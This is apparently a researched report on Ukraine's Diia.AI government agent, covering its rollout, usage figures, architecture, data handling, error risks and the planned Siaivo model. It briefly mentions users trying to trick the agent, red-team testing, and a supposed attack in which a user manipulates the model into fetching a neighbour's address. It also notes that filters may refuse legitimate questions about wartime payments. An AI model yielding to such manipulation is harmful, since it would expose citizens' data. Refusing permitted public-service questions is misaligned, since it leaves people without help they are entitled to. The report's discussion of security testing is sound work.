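# Diia.AI in Ukraine: from a test on the web portal to one million users in the app

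## What Diia and Diia.AI are

On 14 May 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation added an AI agent, Diia.AI, to Diia, the smartphone app in which Ukrainians keep their official documents and apply for public services. The agent had more than one million users within a week, according to deputy minister Valeriia Koval in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*. The ministry had been testing a version on Diia's website since 1 September 2025, with far fewer users.

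### The portal and the app

Diia means "action" in Ukrainian and is also short for *Derzhava i Ya*, "the state and I". The ministry presented the brand in September 2019 under the slogan "state in a smartphone" and released the app on 6 February 2020. At first the app mainly showed driving licences and car registration papers. It later added digital passports, which since August 2021 have had the same legal force inside Ukraine as physical ones. By the end of 2020 the app had about six million users.

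Diia is both a web portal and an app. On the portal, a person logs in to a personal account, applies for services and collects the results. The app holds digital documents and offers services of its own. Official counts of the services vary. At the end of 2025, Fedorov, then the minister, said the portal had more than 160 services for citizens and businesses, according to dev.ua's *1.2 million daily users and over 160 digital services*. Digital State UA's *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users*, from about the same period, reports "70+" services and 33 digital documents. The lower number probably covers only the app, though the article gives it for Diia as a whole.

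The app has far more users than the portal. Koval put the 2026 figures at over 24 million for the app and more than 7 million for the portal. *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* (razomua.media), which draws on ministry statistics from the same year, gives nearly 7 million for the portal. In an October 2025 interview, *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, cited 6 million portal users a year and over 22 million on mobile, and for that reason called the move to the app "the biggest challenge".

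Many people presumably use both products, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Dev.ua's report also attributes Diia's total of 23 million users to the portal. This is almost certainly a mistake, since Ovcharenko had put the portal's users at about a quarter of that number two months earlier. The 24 million users may also include people who open the app only twice a year. Daily use is a better measure of habit. According to Fedorov, 1.2 million people used Diia's services every day at the end of 2025, or about one in twenty of the total.

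Koval says Diia's users amount to more than 70% of citizens over the age of 14. The razomua.media headline gives the share as "every second adult", but 24 million users would be 69% to 80% of the article's own estimate of 30 to 35 million adults. Wartime migration makes the size of the population uncertain. On any of these estimates, most of the country could use an AI agent in the app.

### What the ministry means by an agent

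Diia.AI appears to users as a chat window where they type requests in ordinary language. The software, which runs on Google's Gemini language models, then either explains what to do or delivers the service. The ministry calls it an "agent" because it delivers services. In *Diia.AI*, an article from the week of the portal launch, Fedorov wrote that a chatbot responds to queries, while an agent "takes action based on the user's request".

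In Fedorov's example of advice, Diia.AI directs a person with a damaged home to eRestoration, the state programme for housing damaged in the war, and explains how to submit photographs and send the application to the commission. The person still has to file the application. In the example of a completed service, someone writes "I need an income certificate", and an official statement of their income arrives in their account on the portal, with an email to notify them.

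At its launch, the portal version could complete only one service, the income certificate. The app version started with a different set, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine described in its launch statement, *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). It issues residence extracts, the official record of where a person is registered as living, for adults and children, and it handles traffic fines. According to Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*, the agent posts the fine in the chat with the amount, the date and the details of the violation, the user pays, and a receipt appears in the same conversation.

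Whether Diia.AI is an "agent" depends on the definition, and the ministry has published a stricter one. Its guide to safe use of AI, *Delegate the routine to AI* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026), defines an "assistant" as software that performs only the tasks a person explicitly requests, and an "agent" as software that operates autonomously, without constant human input. The guide calls Diia.AI a "national AI assistant", which fits its definition when a person asks for a document and gets it. With traffic fines, Diia.AI acts more like an agent because the notice appears without a request, but the driver still decides whether to pay. Elsewhere the ministry uses the two words interchangeably, sometimes within a paragraph, so the choice of word in a given announcement matters little.

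Both versions came out as open betas, test releases that anyone can use while the developers keep changing them. On the portal, users can mark each reply "effective" or "ineffective", and choosing "ineffective" opens a form where they can explain why. Fedorov wrote that the team uses these answers to fine-tune the assistant. The ministry also labelled the app version a beta, told users that the agent "is still learning" and asked them to try it with different requests. It has since added functions, including voice input on the portal in July 2026 and credit histories in September, both listed in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *News and events*.

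Diia.AI is in beta, an odd status for software that issues official documents. A week after the app launch, razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) asked who checks the agent's work if it makes a mistake in a certificate. The ministry had not published an error rate or an appeals procedure.

Diia.AI is easy to confuse with the support consultant, a separate chatbot based on ChatGPT that has answered questions to Diia's customer support in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger since June 2025, according to Medvedok's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) lists the two as different products, and the support consultant's count of more than one million people helped is separate from the one million Diia.AI users in the app.

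### "The world's first national AI agent"

The ministry has promoted Diia.AI under this title since the portal launch, but it can reasonably make only a narrower claim. In the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), Fedorov called it the first AI assistant "to deliver government services directly in a chat interface". In a statement carried in UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, the ministry acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain already had AI assistants, but said that only Ukraine's national agent provided the service itself inside the chat. Commenting on the same presentation as Fedorov, President Zelenskyy more modestly called it "one of the world's first".

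Later accounts tend to drop the qualifications. By March 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* described Ukraine as the first country to provide any government services through artificial intelligence, a much broader claim that the ministry's comparison with three countries cannot support. There is not much independent confirmation of the narrower claim either. World Record Book gave Diia.AI an award at a summit in Kyiv in 2025, but Digital State UA's *Ukraine Breaks New Ground*, which announced the award, does not explain how anyone checked other countries' systems. The claim also appears in the OECD's online register of AI policies, in the entry *Diia.AI* (2026), but Ukraine's national contact point added that entry, and its wording closely follows Fedorov's article.

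### The Agentic State

Diia.AI is the most visible part of a larger plan that the ministry calls the Agentic State, in which AI agents offer and complete public services, often before a citizen asks. Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's Chief AI Officer, gave RBC-Ukraine the example of a person who writes "I've had a baby". The agent would set out the necessary paperwork and offer to apply for BabyBox, a support package for newborns. The parent still has to write first in this example, but in his year-end summary Fedorov described a state that proposes solutions "even before your request".

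Officials also use the phrase "Agentic State" for automation that citizens would hardly see. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has appointed Chief AI Officer* defines it as a state where AI agents automate entire government processes instead of individual services, and includes the ministry's internal work. Oleksandr Borniakov, acting minister for the first half of 2026, described AI systems that carry out administrative processes on citizens' behalf, according to Digital State UA's *Why Ukraine’s Agentic State Matters Beyond Ukraine*. Diia.AI, a chat that issues certificates, is a small step towards either version.

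*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) also used the term in May 2025, some months before Diia.AI opened, for a general account of how AI agents could change public administration. Ilves and colleagues presented the account as a starting point for discussion, not a roadmap. The lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia and, as ComplexDiscovery noted, an adviser to Ukraine's First Deputy Prime Minister, the post that Fedorov then held while also heading the ministry.

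The ministry's statements don't make clear how much of the plan exists. Its launch statement in May 2026 described Diia.AI as an agent that "independently offers services tailored to your life situations". Three months later, a new minister, Oksana Ferchuk, described much the same thing as future work. According to InternetUA's *“Дія” почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026), she plans for Diia to read data that the state already holds, such as whether a person is a student or belongs to a group entitled to benefits, and to suggest the programmes and payments open to them. The ministry aimed to launch the first such service by the end of 2026. This suggests that in May 2026, apart from the notices of traffic fines, Diia.AI mostly responded to people's requests.

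### Who supplies the figures

Nearly every usage figure for Diia.AI comes from the ministry, whose leadership changed twice during the rollout. Mykhailo Fedorov had run it since its creation in August 2019 and gave the early figures for the portal. He left on 13 January 2026 to become defence minister. *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* (Muravskyi, 2026) reported on 15 January that the government had by decree named Borniakov, a deputy minister, as acting minister. Borniakov was in charge when the agent entered the app and when the count passed one million, although Koval gave the clearest official statement of that number. Parliament appointed Ferchuk, previously a deputy defence minister responsible for digital development, on 16 July 2026 (*Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry*), so her statements date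 from after the launch.

The ministry also got a new Chief AI Officer, who leads the WINWIN AI Centre of Excellence, a unit the ministry set up in February 2025 to develop AI for the public sector. Tsvok held the post during the portal test and supplied the figures published in March 2026. Roman Kyslyi, a computer scientist who had worked at Deloitte and Visa and lectures at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, took over in mid-May, within days of the app launch. Dev.ua lists expanding Diia.AI with voice and proactive functions among his four tasks. Press reports from those weeks can mislead about who held the post, since razomua.media was still quoting Tsvok as the ministry's head of AI a week after the launch.

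These officials were all reporting on their own ministry's product, and most press coverage repeats their numbers. The closest thing to an outside assessment is OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which credits Diia and the government's data-exchange system with serving over 22 million people but cites the Ukrainian government for part of that evidence. Its review ends in June 2025, before anyone outside the ministry could use Diia.AI.

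## The test on the web portal, September 2025 to May 2026

### From the announcement to the launch

Fedorov announced the assistant in May 2025 at DOU Day, a conference for Ukrainian software developers, and said a beta would open on the portal in June. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), he argued that AI had changed what people expected of software. Users now wondered how a product worked if it did not look like ChatGPT or Gemini, he said, so Diia had to become "an AI product". Scroll.media's *Diia to Become an AI Agent and Spin Off* reported that he also said many users did not know about half of the platform's services. An assistant might help by suggesting services to them.

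He planned for the beta to send people certificates, tell them whether they needed a particular document abroad and find the nearest administrative service centre, where Ukrainians apply for documents in person. The first services would follow gradually over the summer, and voice requests would come later. The ministry had described a different product in February 2025, when it promised an assistant that would take complaints and forward them to the right state body, according to Mezha's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs is actively testing an AI agent*. Its announcements at the September launch did not mention complaints.

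In June the ministry was still testing the assistant internally. Mezha reported that it planned to bring in more testers before a public launch and had not set a date. Sometime that summer the ministry chose the income certificate as the first service, according to UNN's *The first AI service in "Diia" will be a certificate of income*. Fedorov said the assistant would first answer questions, then guide people through applications and send certificates, and eventually handle whole services. In July he said that a beta test of the consultations was under way and that everyone would get access "in the near future", according to dev.ua's *52% of user questions in the "Diia" contact center are answered*. In late August, Komersant Ukrainian's *AI assistant and 6 new services to be launched in Diia* (2025) still described the launch as coming "soon". The public beta opened on 1 September, two to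 three months late.

The ministry does not seem to have given a reason for the delay. Most likely, testing took longer than the ministry expected. In a summary of his talk *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Ovcharenko described "unexpected turbulence" between a promising prototype and a working public system. The team had to deal with hallucinations (false answers that a language model makes up), connect the assistant to old and complicated government registries, and design for security and heavy use.

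Ovcharenko and Fedorov described the testing at IT Arena, a technology conference in Lviv, in September 2025. Testing took about four times as much work as development, according to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS*, and the team had collected 50,000 to 60,000 test messages. The ministry's red team, a group that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, tried every method it could think of. Ovcharenko said very few people had experience testing AI assistants in Ukrainian. Many Ukrainians also write in surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, which made the work harder.

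Neither of them said that these problems had delayed the launch. But June looks optimistic in any case, because when Fedorov named that month, the ministry was still testing the underlying systems, how much load they could handle, and the "token costs", the price of the text a language model reads and writes.

### What the first version could do

The portal version mostly gave users advice. *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal* (Kyrychenko, 2025) gives the examples of how to register as a sole trader and what the state's "Baby Package" is. Fedorov also mentioned advice on selling a car through Diia and choosing a business grant.

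The ministry gave two different figures for the number of services the agent could advise on. It said "over 200" in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025), its October announcement of a partnership with Google, and "more than 150" the following March, in *A global case study from Google* (2026). The number of services probably didn't fall between the two dates. The lower figure covers services on the portal, and the higher one may include the ministry's other projects, such as its business support site, on which the agent also gave advice.

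The agent could also look up a user's own records. According to UNN, the ministry mentioned only property or business data at the launch. A later article by the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, an industry group, gave a longer list: whether the person is registered as an entrepreneur, their tax group, the real estate or land they own, and their pension and insurance records. These lookups are more useful than general advice because the answers are specific to the user, but they do not produce an official document. The ministry's published counts do not separate lookups from ordinary questions.

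The income certificate was the only document the agent could issue. It was a modest first choice, since the state already holds the income data and no official has to make a judgement about the applicant. People could already order the certificate through the portal's usual menus, and Diia.AI gave them another way to do so.

The Ukrainian company Kitsoft built much of the technology for the service, and British and Swiss aid programmes supported the project.

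### The first day

On 2 September Fedorov published figures for the first day, which dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state* reported in full:

- 4,364 unique users
- 19,344 messages
- 6,366 dialogues
- 425 income certificates, or 23% of all those ordered that day

The last figure implies that people ordered about 1,850 income certificates that day, nearly a quarter of them through a feature that had not existed the day before. The ministry was still citing the result six months later, rounded up to "one-quarter".

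The share almost certainly fell afterwards. By 29 September the agent had issued a little over 1,000 certificates, so after the first day it was issuing about 20 a day. On launch day, President Zelenskyy attended a presentation of the agent, the national press covered it, and Fedorov asked people to test it, so some of the 425 may have ordered a certificate just to see whether the agent worked.

Other users tried to break the agent. Ovcharenko discussed their attempts on release day in an interview with DOU, the developers' website that organized the conference. In May 2026, Borniakov said that "a very large part" of the requests during the portal test came from people trying to trick the agent, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. He said the team had to add another layer of protection and that the attempts had since become somewhat less frequent. Dev.ua itself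 attributed "the lion's share" of requests to attackers, which is a stronger claim than its quotes from him support. Either way, the message counts overstate the demand for public services, and the ministry has not published a figure that excludes the attacks.

### Eight months of growth

After the first day, officials published user totals every month or two, usually in a speech or a press release. Fedorov gave the count for late September, which appeared in dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* and, with an exact date, in Glavnoe's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). The next count accompanied the news, reported in Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe's Top GovTech Solution for Citizens*, that the European Commission's Best Cases Awards had named Diia.AI the best entry in the category "Technologies for People". The article called the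 agent "fully operational", although it was still in beta and could issue only one document. Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* reported the last count before the app launch, which Borniakov gave at a ministry summit.

| Date | Users | Messages or requests | Income certificates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 4,364 | 19,344 messages | 425 | dev.ua |
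| Mid-September 2025 | 20,000 | 64,000 messages | – | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
| 29 September 2025 | over 35,000 | – | over 1,000 | Glavnoe |
| About the start of December 2025 | over 120,000 | – | – | Digital State UA |
| End of December 2025 | – | over 1 million requests | over 5,000 | dev.ua |
| 5 February 2026 | over 200,000 | – | – | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | – | over 6,000 | RBC-Ukraine |
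| May 2026 | over 350,000 | about 2 million messages | – | Glavnoe |

The number of users grew at a fairly steady rate. The agent gained about 35,000 in its first month and then between 35,000 and 45,000 a month until May. These are rough estimates, because officials gave round numbers and the March total probably repeats February's. Still, there is no sign that growth on the portal was speeding up before the agent moved to the app.

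The total number of certificates rose by about 4,000 between late September and the end of December, but by only about 1,000 over the next two or three months, while the number of users kept growing. Most people who started using the agent in early 2026 must have wanted something else, such as advice, a look at their records or a chance to try it out.

The million requests at the end of 2025 may not all have gone to Diia.AI. Dev.ua attributes them to "the AI assistant", but the support consultant had also helped nearly a million people by about that time. The figure is still plausible for Diia.AI, given the two million messages that Borniakov reported in May.

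In its report of 15 May 2026 on Borniakov's remarks, dev.ua said the portal test had resulted in more than 350,000 documents issued and more than 6 million requests. The document figure is almost certainly wrong, because the agent had issued about 6,000 certificates by March and could not have issued another 344,000 in two months. The 350,000 is presumably the number of users, which Borniakov had given at the summit. The 6 million is three times his own count of messages, and may be a mistake or a count of something else.

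### Why the ministry began on the portal

In his DOU interview of October 2025, about five weeks after the launch, Ovcharenko said the team had expected about 150,000 requests a month on the portal, according to the ministry's summary. It was already clear, he said, that the number would reach 300,000. He expected a far heavier load in the app because it had more than three times as many users, and warned that it would be "enormous" even if only 25% of users tried the agent.

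He did not say which users he meant, but he had just been talking about the app. A quarter of its 22 million users would be 5.5 million people, almost as many as used the portal in a year. Portal users sent an average of five to six messages each over the whole test. At that rate, 5.5 million people would send about 30 million messages, compared with the 2 million the portal version handled in eight months. Many of those messages might come in the first few days, when curiosity is greatest.

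The team's forecast of 150,000 requests a month for the portal was too low, though perhaps by less than Ovcharenko feared. The 64,000 messages in the first two weeks were in line with the forecast. Over the whole test, the two million messages average about 235,000 a month, which is well above the forecast but below 300,000. This comparison assumes that a "request" in his figures is the same as a "message" in the ministry's. If the software makes several requests to answer one message, the true load was higher.

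Ovcharenko named four tasks for the move to the app: scaling the architecture, integrating with registries, managing the load and, "most importantly", ensuring security. On the portal, the team could work on all four with fewer people at risk from a mistake. For example, when the agent had only thousands of users, the developers learned from the attacks Borniakov described that their first protections were not enough, and could strengthen them before it had millions.

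The need to connect to state registries limited how quickly the team could add services. An agent can issue a document only if it can reach the state system that holds the data, and each new document may need a new connection. Ovcharenko responded by concentrating on the services people used most. He said that twenty services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia and that the ministry would begin with the ten most popular.

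The portal was probably also the easier place to build the first version. It runs on Liquio, a Kitsoft platform that describes each public service in a standard format, with the same kinds of steps and data fields. According to an article from the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, this let the developers connect the agent quickly "without rebuilding government systems". The article is largely an advertisement for Kitsoft's work and quotes two of its executives, so it may exaggerate how easy this was. But a standard format would certainly help, because the developers would not need to write a separate connection for every service.

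### The services that did not arrive

According to Kyrychenko, Fedorov said at the launch that Diia.AI would offer five more services "very soon". The President's office reported that Fedorov presented five other new Diia features to Zelenskyy the same day, so the two lists may have been mixed up. In its vaguer launch text, the ministry also promised to expand the list of services by the end of 2025. A month later, Ovcharenko mentioned ten services.

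None of these was available on the portal when the test ended. In its 14 May 2026 statement on the app launch, the ministry said that it had trained the portal agent to issue income certificates, and it listed the residence extracts and traffic fines as new services for the app. According to *Just say your request* (2026), the ministry's July announcement of voice input on the portal, the income certificate was still the only document that users could order there.

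The ministry explained neither this nor the late start. It may have decided that new services were worth more in the app, where three times as many people would see them, and moved its developers there. The work on registries and security that Ovcharenko described could also have taken up most of their time. Both explanations fit the app's timetable, which slipped as well. Fedorov said on 1 September 2025 that the agent would be in the app "soon", and the ministry was still saying "soon" in February and March 2026.

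## How Diia.AI turns a request into a document or a payment

The language model inside Diia.AI identifies what a person is asking for. Diia's own software then fetches the data and issues the official document, much as it would if the person had found the service in a menu. As far as the public descriptions show, the model does not write the document. The ministry has described only parts of this process in announcements, interviews and conference talks, so some of the steps below are inferences.

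### A request for a residence extract

Suppose a person opens the Diia app, taps the Diia.AI icon and types "I need a residence extract". The request probably goes through six steps:

1. Diia identifies the user from the account they have already logged in to. According to razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen*, the agent does not ask for passport or bank details, because it takes the data from state registries. (Documented.)
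2. A filter checks the message and blocks harmful or suspicious content. (Documented for the portal version in *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry that Ukraine added to the OECD's policy register.)
3. Software between the user and the model, which the ministry calls a gateway, hides any personal data in the message. This particular message has none. (Documented.)
4. Google's Gemini model matches the message to one of Diia's services. (Documented.) It then presumably sends back a short instruction naming the service, which Diia's software carries out. (Inferred.)
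5. Diia's software looks up the user's registered address in a state registry. (Inferred. According to the OECD entry, registry data does not go to the cloud, where Gemini runs, so the lookup has to happen on Diia's side.)
6. The software fills in a fixed official form and issues the extract, "in minutes" according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. (The ministry has documented the result. The fixed form is an inference.)

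The fixed form matters because a language model that composed official documents could make up an address. There is fairly good evidence that Diia uses a fixed form. The Ministry of Digital Transformation told users that they no longer needed to search the menu for the extract, which implies that Diia could already produce one without AI. The ministry has also said that the model has no access to raw personal data. If so, Gemini could not put a name and address on a form.

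This design would also limit the damage from the attacks Borniakov described. If Diia's software fetches records only for the account that made the request, a user who tricks the model into asking for a neighbour's address will not receive it. The ministry's launch statement does not mention such a check, but a system like this would be unsafe without one.

For a child's extract, the software also has to confirm that the user is the child's parent and, if the user has more than one child, identify which child the extract is for. The ministry wrote only that parents can get the document "instantly via a chat request".

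### Certificates, fines and advice

An income certificate on the portal seems to follow the same path until the last step, when the portal places it in the user's personal account. The OECD entry mentions only an email notification after that, while Koval, in a July 2026 column for the news site 24 Kanal, wrote that the document itself also arrives by email. The difference matters for privacy because an emailed certificate leaves Diia's protected systems.

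The ministry calls the traffic fine service "event-driven", meaning that a new fine in the state's records triggers a notice to the user. A simple rule could send this notice without a language model, so the service in which Diia.AI acts most like an agent may be the one that needs the least AI. Users can also ask the app to check for fines, according to Koval.

When someone asks for advice, the agent instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first searches a collection of trusted texts, then gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. If someone asks which documents they need to register as a sole trader, Gemini can write its answer from Diia's description of the service rather than rely on what it learned in training. Ovcharenko described RAG as the team's way to "fight misinformation". Korovin, one of the agent's product managers, also presented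 it as the basis of the portal version in his talk *AI as a Product*.

Some requests fall between advice and a completed service. In Koval's example, a person asks for a criminal record extract, and the agent opens the page where the person can order it. Lookups of a user's own records also belong in this group.

| Example | What starts it | Registry data needed in the chat | What the user gets |
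|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for registering as a sole trader | User's question | No | A list of documents |
| Criminal record extract | User's request | Probably not | The page for ordering it |
| Insurance record | User's request | Yes | Information from the record |
| Income certificate (portal) | User's request | Yes | An official document |
| Residence extract (app) | User's request | Yes | An official document |
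| Traffic fine (app) | A new fine in state records | Yes | A notice and a payment link |

Both razomua.media and dev.ua listed the income certificate among the app version's features at launch, but the ministry's statement places it on the portal.

### Voice input

Since July 2026, people have also been able to talk to the agent on the portal. They press a button, ask a question and get the answer aloud and as text. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the voice version can do everything the typed chat can, including ordering an income certificate, and it switches on only after the user agrees in the settings. ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, supplied the speech technology. The ministry did not say in its announcement whether recordings of users go to ElevenLabs' servers.

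In October the ministry aimed to bring voice to the app by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). This conflicts with Koval's July column, which said that app users could already ask by voice to check their fines, pull up a child's birth certificate, share a car's registration document or donate to the armed forces. The October account is probably right, since the ministry's July announcement covers only the portal. Koval may have been describing what the app could already do in response to typed requests.

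### Gemini on Google's cloud

In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation said Diia.AI used Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper Gemini models. Diia.AI uses the model through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building software with the company's models. The rest of the system runs on servers inside what the ministry calls Diia's "secure perimeter".

It is unclear which version of Gemini Diia.AI now uses. The ministry called it "Gemini Flash" in March 2026 and only "Gemini" in its launch statement in May. A newer version may well have replaced 2.0 Flash, since developers can change models on a cloud platform without users noticing. A new model may still answer the same question differently, and the team would have to repeat at least some of its testing.

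The OECD entry describes the model as "fine-tuned on Ukraine's internal digital infrastructure". Fine-tuning normally means training an existing model further on selected examples. Since infrastructure is an unusual thing to train a model on, the phrase may mean only that the team connected Gemini to Diia's systems and service descriptions.

### What reaches Google

In its May 2026 launch statement, the ministry wrote that personal data "does not enter the public Gemini model" and that Diia processes it only within its own perimeter. A day later, dev.ua reported a more detailed explanation from Borniakov. He said intermediary software encodes the personal data in a request, sends the encoded version to the model, and decodes the reply so that the user sees normal text. By his account, requests go to Google's cloud, but without readable personal data.

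Both accounts can be true. If a user gives a relative's name and date of birth and asks whether that relative qualifies for a housing grant, the gateway could replace the name with "Person 1" and the date with "Date 1". Gemini would write an answer about Person 1, and the gateway would put the name back. Dev.ua's report also uses the word "encrypts", but the software probably substitutes labels in roughly this way, because Gemini could not answer a fully encrypted question.

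Other official statements support Borniakov's version. In Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), Fedorov said the system "depersonalized" citizens' data and hid it from the model. In March 2026 the ministry wrote that the model answered only from anonymised information.

Some of the ministry's wording is less reliable. Its October 2025 statement that user data "is not fed into the Gemini model" is too broad if taken literally, because a typed question is itself user data and the model has to receive some form of it. The claim about the "public" model is not very reassuring, because Diia.AI uses Gemini through Vertex AI, not the public chatbot. The claim could therefore be true even if Google's cloud received every request in full. Borniakov's explanation is the most informative because it describes a mechanism.

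Software can find tax numbers and dates fairly easily because they follow patterns, but identifying details in free text are harder to detect. "I am the only doctor in my village and my house burned down in March" contains no name or number but could still identify the writer. Misspellings and surzhyk would make detection harder still. The ministry's descriptions of the gateway do not include a test of how often it misses such details.

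Under the EU's data protection rules, this data would be *pseudonymised* rather than "anonymised", because the same software can decode it. Pseudonymised data still counts as personal data in the hands of anyone who can reverse the coding.

According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), Gemini does not store user data or use it for further training. But the ministry also asks users to rate the agent's replies and leave comments, and tells them that it is "constantly training" the AI. Both statements can be true if the developers use the feedback to improve the instructions, filters and source texts used with Gemini, without changing Google's model.

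In its announcements, the ministry does not say which types of data the gateway hides, in which country Google processes the requests or how long Diia keeps the conversations. Nor does it mention a privacy notice or terms of use, which would normally cover such points. According to razomua.media, the ministry has said in general terms that Diia.AI meets the portal's standards for protecting personal data. The portal saves the full text of each user's chats, so Diia holds a growing record of what people ask the state, regardless of what reaches Google.

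The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture, by contrast, processes permit documents on its own systems, using one of Google's downloadable Gemma models. According to dev.ua, Google said the ministry chose this approach because AI in Ukrainian public services had to run in closed infrastructure, without external connections to AI providers or dependence on the cloud. Diia.AI does not fit that description. The rule may apply only to certain kinds of data, in which case the gateway could be what allows Diia.AI to use Vertex AI. Or Google may have overstated the rule.

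### The planned move to Siaivo

The ministry now wants to rely less on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 Kyslyi told 24 Kanal that personal data, like any other data, should stay in Ukraine. A month later ZN.ua, citing Reuters, reported that the ministry would favour models it could run on Ukraine's own servers. In February, by contrast, the ministry had praised Google's cloud for protecting government data from Russian missile strikes.

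Siaivo ("radiance") is a Ukrainian language model that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is developing with Kyivstar, a mobile operator. Kyivstar builds and pays for the model, and the ministry coordinates the experts and the training data. The ministry said in *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (2026), an appeal for Ukrainian texts, that the national model would be the basis for AI assistants in the public sector.

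It is not certain that Diia.AI will use Siaivo, the national LLM. On 10 August 2026 InternetUA, in a summary of an interview with Ferchuk, listed Diia.AI among the services that Siaivo would support. The next day, Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027* quoted Ferchuk as saying that she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. She was answering a question about whether people would use Siaivo through the app or a separate interface, so she may have meant only that the app would not offer it as a general chatbot. In that case, the ministry could still use Siaivo to run Diia.AI. Neither article gives a date for a switch.

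Siaivo is also running late. According to Економічна правда, the developers planned a first version for December 2025 and then a public test in late spring 2026. They missed both dates. In June they were testing a small prototype privately, as dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested* reported. This was probably the model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that the team was using to practise before paying for a larger one. By the end of September, Kyivstar had a version with 26 billion parameters, according to EconoTimes.

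The developers were still working on the training data in November, when InternetUA reported that they wanted volunteers to compare automatically recognised text with scans of the original documents. In August, Ferchuk planned to have a test version by the end of December and open it to the public in January 2027. Even if the team meets that schedule, Diia.AI will almost certainly still be running on Gemini at the start of 2027.

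The developers are building Siaivo on Google's Gemma, so it will not make Ukraine independent of Google's technology. Reports differ on whether they are using Gemma 3 or Gemma 4, and they may have used the older version for the prototype and the newer one for the full model. But the state could run Siaivo on its own servers, so users' questions would not have to leave Ukraine. That would make the gateway's mistakes much less serious.

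Siaivo may not need to match the best foreign models to do this job. Kyslyi conceded that competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on answer quality was hard, but argued that small open models answer well when developers connect them to the right sources. Diia.AI already works this way. Its model mostly has to choose from a list of services and put retrieved text into plain language.

### When the agent gets something wrong

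A false statement in an official document is probably not the main risk. If Diia's software fills in a fixed form, an incorrect address on a residence extract would usually come from the registry, and the person would have got the same error through the menu. The agent could still choose the wrong document, such as the parent's extract instead of the child's, but the user has a good chance of noticing before handing it in.

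Bad advice is harder to spot. Gemini writes these answers itself, and it may leave out a condition or invent a requirement even when it has the right text. The text may also be out of date. Razomua.media pointed out that an error could make someone miss a deadline or lose a payment, which is much worse than a poor answer from an ordinary chatbot. The ministry uses the two measures Ovcharenko described, retrieval to keep replies close to official texts and guardrails to block unsafe ones. Both should reduce errors, but neither can guarantee a correct answer.

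The filters might also block legitimate questions. The ministry has limited the agent to public services and told it to avoid politics and the war, but many questions about public services in Ukraine are also about the war. For example, Razomua.media says the agent might refuse to answer a question about payments to displaced people from occupied areas.

A mistake involving a traffic fine could directly cost the user money. The police may have fined the wrong person, or the records may not yet show a payment. The ministry's launch statement explains how to pay a fine in the chat but not how to contest one, and a convenient payment link may encourage people to pay fines they could have challenged.

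Razomua.media asked who would be liable if the agent produced an incorrect document with legal force, or whether users would have only a "dislike" button. The ministry's launch statement does not cover this. On ordinary principles, the body that keeps a registry should correct a wrong record, and the ministry should be responsible for software that issues the wrong document. Responsibility for bad advice is much less clear, because the user acts on it. A person who missed a deadline after following the agent's instructions might have to persuade another government office to accept that as an excuse.

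A law on AI may eventually help. Glavcom reported in June 2026 that a working group would draft one by the end of the year. The ministry's guidance for public bodies and companies, *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (April 2026), covers risk assessment, data protection and human oversight, but it only makes recommendations. A citizen with a complaint about Diia.AI would need something more specific.

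According to razomua.media, nobody had publicly announced an independent audit of the agent by the time it reached the app. The ministry's launch statement gives no error rate and does not explain how to appeal against a mistake. Users' ratings could provide a rough measure of how often the agent fails, but they would probably miss some of the worst errors, since a person who gets a confident but wrong answer may well rate it as good.

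## The launch in the mobile app and the growth in users

### The launch on 14 May 2026

Borniakov announced the app version at the Mintsyfra Summit, the ministry's conference ("Mintsyfra" is the ministry's short name in Ukrainian). People could use it the same day by installing the app's latest update and opening the chat through the Diia.AI icon.

The agent could complete only three of the app's services: a residence extract for an adult, one for a child, and payment of a traffic fine. In August, Ferchuk told parliament's digital transformation committee that the app had more than 70 services and the portal more than 200. For most of the others, the agent could at best explain the rules or direct users to the service. In the week after the launch, razomua.media reported that the agent could also check the status of documents and explain how to join Diia.City, a special tax and legal regime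 for technology companies.

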